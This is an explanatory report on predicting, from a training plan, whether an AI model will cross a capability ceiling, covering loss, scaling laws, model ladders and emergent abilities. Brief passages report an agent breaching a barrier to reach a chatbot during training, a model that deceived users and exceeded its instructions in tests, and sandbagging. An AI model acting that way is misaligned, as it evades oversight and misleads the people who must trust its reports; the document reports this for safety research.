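# Predicting before training whether an AI model will cross a capability ceiling

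## What a forecast for a capability ceiling has to say

A capability ceiling is an agreed limit on an AI system's abilities, expressed as a test result or another measurable quantity. A ceiling might rule out any model that can exploit more than a fixed share of the software flaws in a test set. Most company policies have applied such limits at release, but in late 2026 the heads of two leading developers asked for limits that would apply earlier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds.

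When a limit applies to training, nobody can test the model because it does not exist yet. Someone must use the developer's plan to predict whether the finished system will exceed the ceiling. The plan includes the model's size, the amount of data, the computing budget, and some idea of the post-training to follow.

### How a plan becomes a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. The parameters start out random, so the model's output is noise. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. It repeats this across an enormous body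 of text. Every so often, the engineers save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a working but unfinished model that they can test or go back to when a run goes wrong.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training covers everything developers do to the model afterwards. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the overall process as building a predictor and then eliciting its latent abilities, though he grants that newer methods can blur the line between the phases.

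In principle, testing comes last. Testers give the model downstream tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or finding software flaws. They need to measure the best performance the model can give to tell whether it crosses a ceiling. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that testers apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before measuring, since people will use the enhanced model.

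### Loss and perplexity by hand

Engineers track pretraining mainly by the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting tokens from text held out of the training data.

A held-out text might have three tokens, "the cat slept", to which a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

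A better model might give the same three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. No model can reach these values on real text, because the text is not fully predictable.

Loss, cross-entropy and log-perplexity are three names for the same quantity. Small differences in loss matter a good deal. OpenAI uses its internal codebase as held-out text, and puts the loss on it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. That gap of 0.08 separates a fluent chatbot from a model that could reason usefully in steps. The figures hold only for that text and that tokenization, so another developer's 0.91 may mean something quite different.

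### Compute and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. For a common type of language model, engineers estimate roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can calculate this before buying any chip time, and has a strong financial reason to get it right. Training compute is known in advance more firmly than any other quantity in the forecast, which is one reason the EU's AI Act uses it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

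As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a limit set in raw FLOP loosens each year. Anthropic acknowledged this in the regulatory framework it published in June 2026, which starts from 10^25 FLOP but, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would eventually move to thresholds based on capability. Effective compute corrects for better methods by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed for the same result. If a new method reaches a given loss with a quarter of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25 on the old method's scale. The multiplier depends on which result is compared, since a method that saves a factor of four on loss may save more or less on a coding test.

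### Why the verdict is worth more before the run

Testing a finished model is much easier than predicting what an unfinished one will be able to do, and Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that capability forecasts were probably still highly unreliable. The argument for forecasting anyway is that things can go wrong before a model is released, or even before its training ends.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's parameters, and employees can misuse the model in secret. The model itself may pursue aims that nobody intended, even during training. METR also observes that training is harder to undo than release. A company can end the harm from public use by withdrawing a model, but thieves can still steal the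 parameters from its servers.

AI misbehaviour has already occurred during training. An OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Querying a chatbot is a minor breach, but the agent got through a barrier that was supposed to stop it. OpenAI now says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers should train frontier models without any live internet access.

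A developer could delete a model that turned out too capable, but the cost of training makes this unlikely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that GPT-4 occupied around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. It also cites an estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI that a run a hundred times larger would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had deceived users and exceeded its instructions in tests. The company still hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That may well be reasonable, since the problem was the model's conduct and OpenAI did not claim that it was too capable.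 But the case suggests that developers will rarely give up a model when they decide not to release it.

Delaying a training run can set a company back against its competitors. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Both companies were mainly waiting for their safeguards to catch up. Neither had to predict a model's score, which is harder than deciding to wait and is necessary for applying a capability ceiling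 before training.

Another, more drastic reason to want the forecast early is that with sufficiently capable systems there may be no second attempt. Engineers ordinarily learn where a limit lies by exceeding it and repairing the damage. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, describes a stage at which AI systems take hugely consequential actions, in ways people struggle to understand and at a pace they cannot match. It judges recovery from a major error at that stage unlikely. If that is right, the developer has to know whether a model will cross the ceiling before the first model that capable exists. The argument concerns systems more capable than any yet studied, and the essay assumes that risk and capability rise together fairly predictably. Readers who expect dangerous abilities to come slowly, with many chances to intervene, will give the argument less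 weight.

### The chain from plan to ability

No single formula predicts from a training plan whether a model will cross a capability ceiling, so a forecaster has to make three predictions, each with a different kind of error. They use the plan to predict the loss, the loss to predict a test score, and the score to predict what the system can do in the world after post-training.

**From plan to loss.** Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses (a scaling law), and extend it to predict the large model's loss. This is by most accounts the dependable part of the forecast, but the extrapolation can still fail. A curve that fits small runs may bend at larger ones, and it may not apply to a new model with a different architecture or data. Even an error that looks tiny may matter, because the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08.

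A forecaster who converts predicted loss into a task score may assume the wrong shape of curve. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in certain cases further scaling restored the trend. They also note that on other tasks the score seemed to jump while the loss fell gradually. Suppose a score stays near 10% until the loss falls to 0.80, then climbs steadily to 60% at a loss of 0.76. Within that range, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by 25 points. A forecaster whose models all had losses above 0.80 would have no data on the climb. Some forecasters fit scores directly to compute instead, but they still have to guess the shape of the curve.

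**From task score to ability in the world.** The main source of error is post-training, including methods that nobody has invented when the forecast is due. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, greatly increases what models can do but, as OpenAI acknowledges, does not lower their perplexity. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the gain from post-training could equal that from up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. They suggested a buffer of about a factor of ten for future methods and doubted that post-training would let a model skip generations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi infers from OpenAI's published losses that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all the progress in between to post-training and reasoning. If he reads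 the losses correctly, Heim and Koessler's doubt now looks mistaken.

Errors from post-training mostly make forecasts too low, because developers keep the methods that improve a model and drop the rest. Errors from the tests can go in either direction. A tidy benchmark may overstate the ability of a model that would struggle in a real company's network. Poor elicitation, or a model that underperforms on purpose ("sandbagging"), will make the model look weaker than it is.

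The forecast does not have to estimate how much harm an ability will do, which depends on who has it and how good the defences are. Whoever sets the ceiling must consider that harm, but the forecaster only has to say which side of the ceiling the model will land on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds for compute, capability and risk, and treats capability as an imperfect guide to risk and compute as a worse one.

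### Two ways to be wrong

Because error can enter in so many places, a forecast should give the probability that the model will cross the ceiling, rather than a flat statement that it will stay below. Suppose the ceiling is a score of 70 on some test and the forecaster predicts 60, which leaves a safety margin of 10 points. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the probability of crossing is about 11%. With a standard deviation of 16 points, it is about 27%. A cautious developer might start the training run at 11% and refuse it at 27%, even though the predicted score is the same. A predicted score is therefore nearly useless without a record of past errors from which to estimate that probability.

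A missed crossing occurs when the forecaster clears a run and the model ends up above the ceiling. A false alarm occurs when the developer delays or abandons a run whose model would have stayed below it. A wider safety margin reduces missed crossings but causes more false alarms; only a more accurate forecast can reduce both. The right margin depends on how bad each mistake is. Somebody who thinks a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should refuse any run with more than a 5% chance of crossing, though turning such a judgement into a numerical rule is a further problem.

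A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, who loses months to competitors, while much of the harm from a missed crossing falls on the public. A developer who grades its own forecasts therefore has a reason to tolerate more risk than outsiders would. False alarms are also harder to detect than missed crossings, because if the developer cancels the run, there is no model to test the forecast against.

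### Four positions

Those who trust scaling laws think developers can extrapolate from smaller runs. In a talk excerpted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team called test loss predictable and linked lower loss to greater intelligence. Sceptics think some abilities arrive without warning. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, says nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Other researchers suspect that the jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) cites this as one reason to question such abilities. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would use pretraining loss, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for the limit, so that developers could agree where to stop without first knowing which abilities lie beyond it.

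## The case for predicting capability from scaling laws

Researchers who trust scaling laws expect few surprises from a well-planned training run, because they see the large model as only a bigger version of small ones the developer has already measured. Their confidence began with experiments at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022.

### The early experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models on text from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers also varied the models' shape (many thin layers or a few wide ones), the length of the passages, and the amount of text processed before each parameter update.

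Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a model's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss, as long as the total number of parameters stayed fixed. Model size, data and compute had much larger effects, and each followed a power law. Multiplying one of them by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed percentage, provided neither of the other two was holding the model back. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of flattening at the upper end, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must level off before reaching zero. Dario Amodei, who now wants capability thresholds for training, co-wrote the paper.

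Kaplan and colleagues' curves were good, but they gave bad advice on how to use extra compute. They recommended using most of it to make models larger, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Over the next two years, developers built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced the mistake partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters and which engineers lower on a schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, and a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point. This made training on less data look less effective than it was.

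Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to split a compute budget between model size and data. In the first, they held model size fixed and varied the amount of data. In the second, they set nine compute budgets and varied model size within each. In the third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. With all three methods, they found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as the budget increases.

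Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this with a large training run. DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Nobody following the advice of 2020 would have built Chinchilla. Its design was based on results from small models, and it performed as expected. Successes like this make people trust the method.

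### The formula, with numbers

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the fit supplies.

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Each of these two terms shrinks only as its own quantity grows, so a developer who adds parameters without adding data soon gains very little.

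For example, the published constants for Chinchilla are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need a hundred times the compute. Its two terms would be 0.038 and 0.086, for a loss of about 1.81. The extra compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove but does not change the floor.

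Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants were wrong. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding the exponents for print had added to the error.

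| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The main finding held up, and the corrected formula agrees with it better than the published one did. The corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla, while the published one implied about 70. But Hoffmann and colleagues had claimed too much precision. They gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reanalyzed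 the published figures with a more exact method and again found that the true range was more than forty times as wide.

The correction is modest for someone dividing up a budget, but it would matter more to someone enforcing a ceiling. If a regulator had set a limit at a loss of 1.85, the published constants would put the hundredfold run past it, while the corrected ones would put the run safely short of it. The mistake came from the fitting, not from anything unusual about the models, and it stood for two years in one of the most influential papers in the field.

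The formula may also have the wrong shape for long extrapolations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between the small runs and the large one widens. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curve in their data, so that a line through the smallest models gave different predictions from a line through the largest, but they left this for later work. However, they designed the formula to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, which requires much less accuracy than forecasting the loss of a model a thousand times larger.

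### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

The best-known forecast of a frontier model appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI built its training software and methods to behave the same way at every scale. People who trust scaling laws often stress that a run is predictable if engineers work to make it so.

To predict the loss on held-out text, in this case OpenAI's internal codebase, OpenAI used a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, in which compute (C) is the only input and c is again the floor. It fitted the formula to models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. It reports that the prediction matched the final loss with high accuracy but does not quantify the error. Its chart gives compute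 as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

Loss on a codebase does not measure whether a model can write a working program, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that produce correct code. Small models have very low pass rates, but testers can still measure them by letting a model try the same problem many times. OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, fell roughly as a power of compute.

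The logarithm makes a weak model's results usable. In a made-up example, a small model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, which gives a negative log pass rate of 3.91. If that figure halves along the fitted curve when compute increases a thousandfold, the large model's predicted figure is about 1.96, which corresponds to a pass rate of 14%. A tester who gave each model one attempt would probably have recorded two failures and seen no trend.

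OpenAI made this forecast from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. The method works only for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in a large number of tries, so OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The report gives no forecast for the whole test, on which GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-3.5 scored 48%.

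Extrapolation would have failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking on the odds, even when the outcome suggests the opposite. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and OpenAI's earlier models had got worse with size. GPT-4 reversed the trend, scoring far better than the smaller models' results would have predicted. OpenAI itself cited the case as an example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

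This is strong evidence that a developer can forecast a large model's loss, and decent evidence that it can forecast a coding score on problems that small models can sometimes solve. But a ceiling on dangerous coding ability would have to cover harder problems, like the 15 that OpenAI left out, and OpenAI had nothing to extrapolate from for those.

### From loss to a test score

OpenAI's method for HumanEval went straight from compute to a score. Most later forecasts have used two steps, with a loss in between.

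Both steps usually rely on task loss, which measures a model's average error on the text of the correct answer in a multiple-choice test. Testers calculate it from the probability the model assigns to that text, just as they do for ordinary text. Task loss keeps falling as models improve, even while they still pick the wrong option. Testers count the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

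Step one fits a curve to the small models' task losses and extends it to predict the large model's loss. The curve can be a version of Hoffmann's formula or a simpler line of loss against compute.

**Step two** links the task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which has the form

accuracy = c + h / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here c is the score from guessing, h is the difference between c and the top score, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is S-shaped because a model with a high loss can only guess, a model with a very low loss gets nearly everything right, and the score rises in between.

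On a test with four options, c is 25% and h is 75%. With m at 0.8 and k at 10 (again invented values), a model with a task loss of 1.1 scores 29%. A loss of 0.9 gives 45%, 0.7 gives 80%, and 0.5 gives 96%. Each step lowers the loss by 0.2, but the score rises about 35 points in the middle step and about 17 in each of the other two. To locate the steep part of the curve, a forecaster needs at least a few models whose scores have already started to rise.

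Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for a model with 405 billion parameters, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta first trained small models with compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, found the best size at each budget, and used those models to predict the large model's task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then fitted an S-curve relating task loss to accuracy, using both the small models and its previous family, Llama 2. The Llama 2 models had used more compute than the small models, so they filled in the upper part of the curve, although their data mix and tokenizer were different.

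The flagship used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small run, and Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the flagship's score. Meta also used the small models to choose the flagship's size, which suggests it trusted the method enough to commit a lot of money to it. Extrapolating from the small models gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to the 405 billion and 15.6 trillion that Meta chose.

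Still, ARC Challenge was a fairly easy target by 2024. After post-training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 94.8% on it and the flagship 96.9%, and GPT-4 had a similar score. Near the top of the S-curve, a large error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy only slightly. Meta published this forecast for one benchmark, and a benchmark on which the flagship was still halfway up the curve would test the method better.

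### Model ladders

The most useful public test comes from the Allen Institute for AI, because it covers several benchmarks and gives the errors for each. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the benchmark performance of two of the institute's own models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with one model of each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder used less than 1% of the compute for the two target models.

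The targets lay well outside this range. They were larger than any model on the ladder and were trained on far more data for their size (nearly 600 tokens per parameter for the smaller one). For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to the task loss of each benchmark. For the second, they fitted an S-curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the 16 runs. To keep the curve sensible where the small models did badly, they added an artificial point where zero loss gives a perfect score.

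On four of the eight benchmarks, MMLU and three tests of everyday common sense, the predicted accuracy was within 2 points for both models. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The worst forecasts were for ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta had done well, with an error of about 17% of the true score. The ladder had predicted too high a loss on the questions, and so too low a score. This is the dangerous direction of error for a capability ceiling because it leads to missed crossings.

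An average error of 4 points is good for the compute used. It might be small enough to predict whether a model will cross a ceiling 15 points above the forecast, but it would help very little if the ceiling were only 3 points above. Bhagia and colleagues then used the same ladder to predict the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model and found larger errors, though the benchmarks that had been easy to predict stayed relatively easy. Their models were also small compared with frontier models. Training the 13-billion-parameter one took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what Llama 3 took.

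Predicting loss was the less accurate step in this two-step forecast, though it is usually considered the safer one. The first step missed the true task loss by 5% to 7% on average, while the second step, given the true loss, missed the accuracy by under 4%. Loss on a few hundred exam questions is much noisier than loss on a large body of text, and the earlier successes all involved large bodies of text.

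Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skip the middle step and fit accuracy directly to compute, arguing in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the errors from the two steps compound. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from model size and data in one step, with a different formula, their average error was over 30 points.

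### What has to stay the same

All of these forecasts assume that the large model has the same architecture, learning-rate schedule and other training settings as the small ones, properly adjusted for size. Kaplan's misleading advice shows how neglecting one setting can distort a whole set of curves.

Meta's report describes a small-scale result that did not carry over to a larger model. Some developers finish pretraining with a short stretch on high-quality data, lowering the learning rate as they go. When Meta did this with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, its 8-billion-parameter model gained 24% on one and 6.4% on the other, but its 405-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. A forecaster who added the small model's gain to the prediction for the large one would have overestimated its score, and might have wrongly predicted that it would cross a capability ceiling.

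The data mix must also stay the same. Bhagia and colleagues trained every model in their ladder on the same mixture as the targets, and Meta trained its small models on the mixture it planned for the flagship. Llama 2 was an exception, but Meta used it only to link loss to accuracy, a relationship that may depend less on the recipe. A developer who changes the mixture needs a new ladder, which is affordable at about 1% of the cost of the main run. People who trust scaling laws tend to think developers can meet this condition by being disciplined. But the developer has to finalize the plan before making the forecast, and cannot improve the data halfway through the run and keep the old prediction.

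A third condition is that the small models must score above chance on the test, which is harder to ensure by being careful. Bhagia and colleagues gave up on the ordinary multiple-choice format, in which the model names the letter of its answer, because models don't learn to use it until they have several billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. OpenAI left out its 15 hardest problems. All three had a legitimate reason, since there is no trend to extrapolate when every model fails. But small models fail completely at the abilities that people most want a ceiling for, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks.

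The usual answer is to find a finer measure that starts to improve earlier, as the pass rate over many attempts did for HumanEval and the task loss did for ARC. This seems promising where the test has a known right answer. The equivalent measure is less clear for an attack that takes hundreds of steps and has many possible routes.

Predicting capability from scaling laws also relies on the assumption that pretraining settles most of what a model can do. There was little reason to question this in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the score at the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the final stage on better data. Even an accurate forecast of this kind may describe an intermediate model that nobody will use.

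### When a forecast fails

When a large model misses its forecast, people who hold this view usually look for a fault in the small experiments rather than conclude that the model was unpredictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the best case for doing so in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They accept that scaling laws have often disappointed, and cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of downstream tasks scaled reliably. But they attribute much of the trouble with the loss curves to poor tuning. Engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate for every run, and small models are far more sensitive to these settings than large ones.

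Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations at each size will therefore tend to get small models that fall short of their best loss and a large model that comes close to it, so the curve fitted through them will be wrong.

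Others attribute forecasting errors to the choice of measure. Bhagia and colleagues' forecast for ARC Challenge was off by 17% when they used task loss as the intermediate measure. Using loss on general web text reduced the error for the smaller target model to 1.4%, but made the forecast for MMLU worse. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from extrapolating a 7-billion-parameter model's scores from earlier to later in training. On ARC Challenge, two forecasts from loss were typically off by 7 and 13 points, while a forecast from a different measure was off by 2. On ARC Easy, however, one of the loss forecasts was almost exact, while the forecast from the other measure was off by about 5 points.

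These explanations are plausible, and some are certainly right, but they are given only after a forecast has failed. If a forecaster can always find a setting that needed more tuning or a measure that would have worked better, no failure counts against the method, and its successes count for less too. Whoever approves a training run needs to know beforehand whether the small models were good enough.

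A forecaster can make some checks in advance. Lourie and colleagues describe a statistical test for whether tuning has gone far enough, based on how the results of randomly chosen settings cluster near the best one. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the largest ladder model's results varied over its last ten checkpoints, and found that benchmarks with a noisier loss tended to have larger forecasting errors. A forecaster therefore has reason to widen the safety margin for those benchmarks before the run starts. Noise does not reliably predict forecasting error, though, because ARC Challenge had only about average noise and still had the worst forecast of the eight benchmarks.

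Even with perfect tuning, Lourie and colleagues advise against relying on the exact numbers, because small errors compound as the curve gets longer. They prefer to use small experiments to determine which of two designs will work better at scale. That comparison is most of what a developer wants from a scaling law, but predicting whether a model will cross a capability ceiling requires the number itself and a record of past forecasts. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

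## The case that some abilities arrive without warning

Sceptics about forecasting mostly accept the scaling laws for loss, but they object to predicting abilities from loss. On some tasks, a small model and one ten times larger both score no better than chance, while a still larger model gets most answers right. A forecaster who had tested only the first two models would have had no trend to extend.

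### How many tasks, and at what scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. When scores are plotted against training compute, they stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. Most of the paper's evidence comes from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Testers usually gave the model a prompt with a few solved examples and a new question, without training it further.

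To count these abilities, they used BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 tasks by hand. On 67 of them, scores stayed near chance until models reached some scale and then rose substantially. Scores rose smoothly on 58, and no model beat chance on 45. The other 40 were too noisy or fitted none of these patterns. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later raised the total from 67 to 137 by adding 51 topics from the MMLU exam, seven results from other papers, and 12 prompting or training methods. Since the 51 topics all belong to one exam, 67 out of 210 is a better guide than 137 to how common the pattern was.

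The compute at which scores left chance level varied widely, and so did the spacing of the models on either side of the jump.

| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | First model clearly above chance | Gap in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 times |
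| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 times |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same thing in two sentences?) | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7 billion, 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 66 times |

The GPT-3 result is the most striking because only a doubling of compute separates failure from the first signs of success. The Chinchilla result is much weaker because no model filled the 66-fold gap, and the score may have climbed steadily somewhere inside it. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that a denser series of models might show a smooth climb, but argues that the flat scores below the climb would still not have shown where it starts.

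Experts misjudged why GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different design. PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

Wei and colleagues also found no clear trend in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent less often than they had expected, while social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the categories with the highest share of emergent tasks. The threshold also varied between models. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, even with more parameters and more compute, possibly because PaLM had better data. If one developer's models lack an ability at a given compute level, another developer's models may therefore still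 have it at that level.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable tasks

Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who helped discover the scaling laws, hold this view too. They co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which argues that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. On three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. A family of Google models that wrote short programs went from 6% to 13% when their size doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

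Both halves of the claim can be true because the loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one task contributes very little to it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a given day. Suppose three-digit sums account for one token in a million, and a model's average loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The overall loss would fall by only 0.000005, too little to notice next to the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

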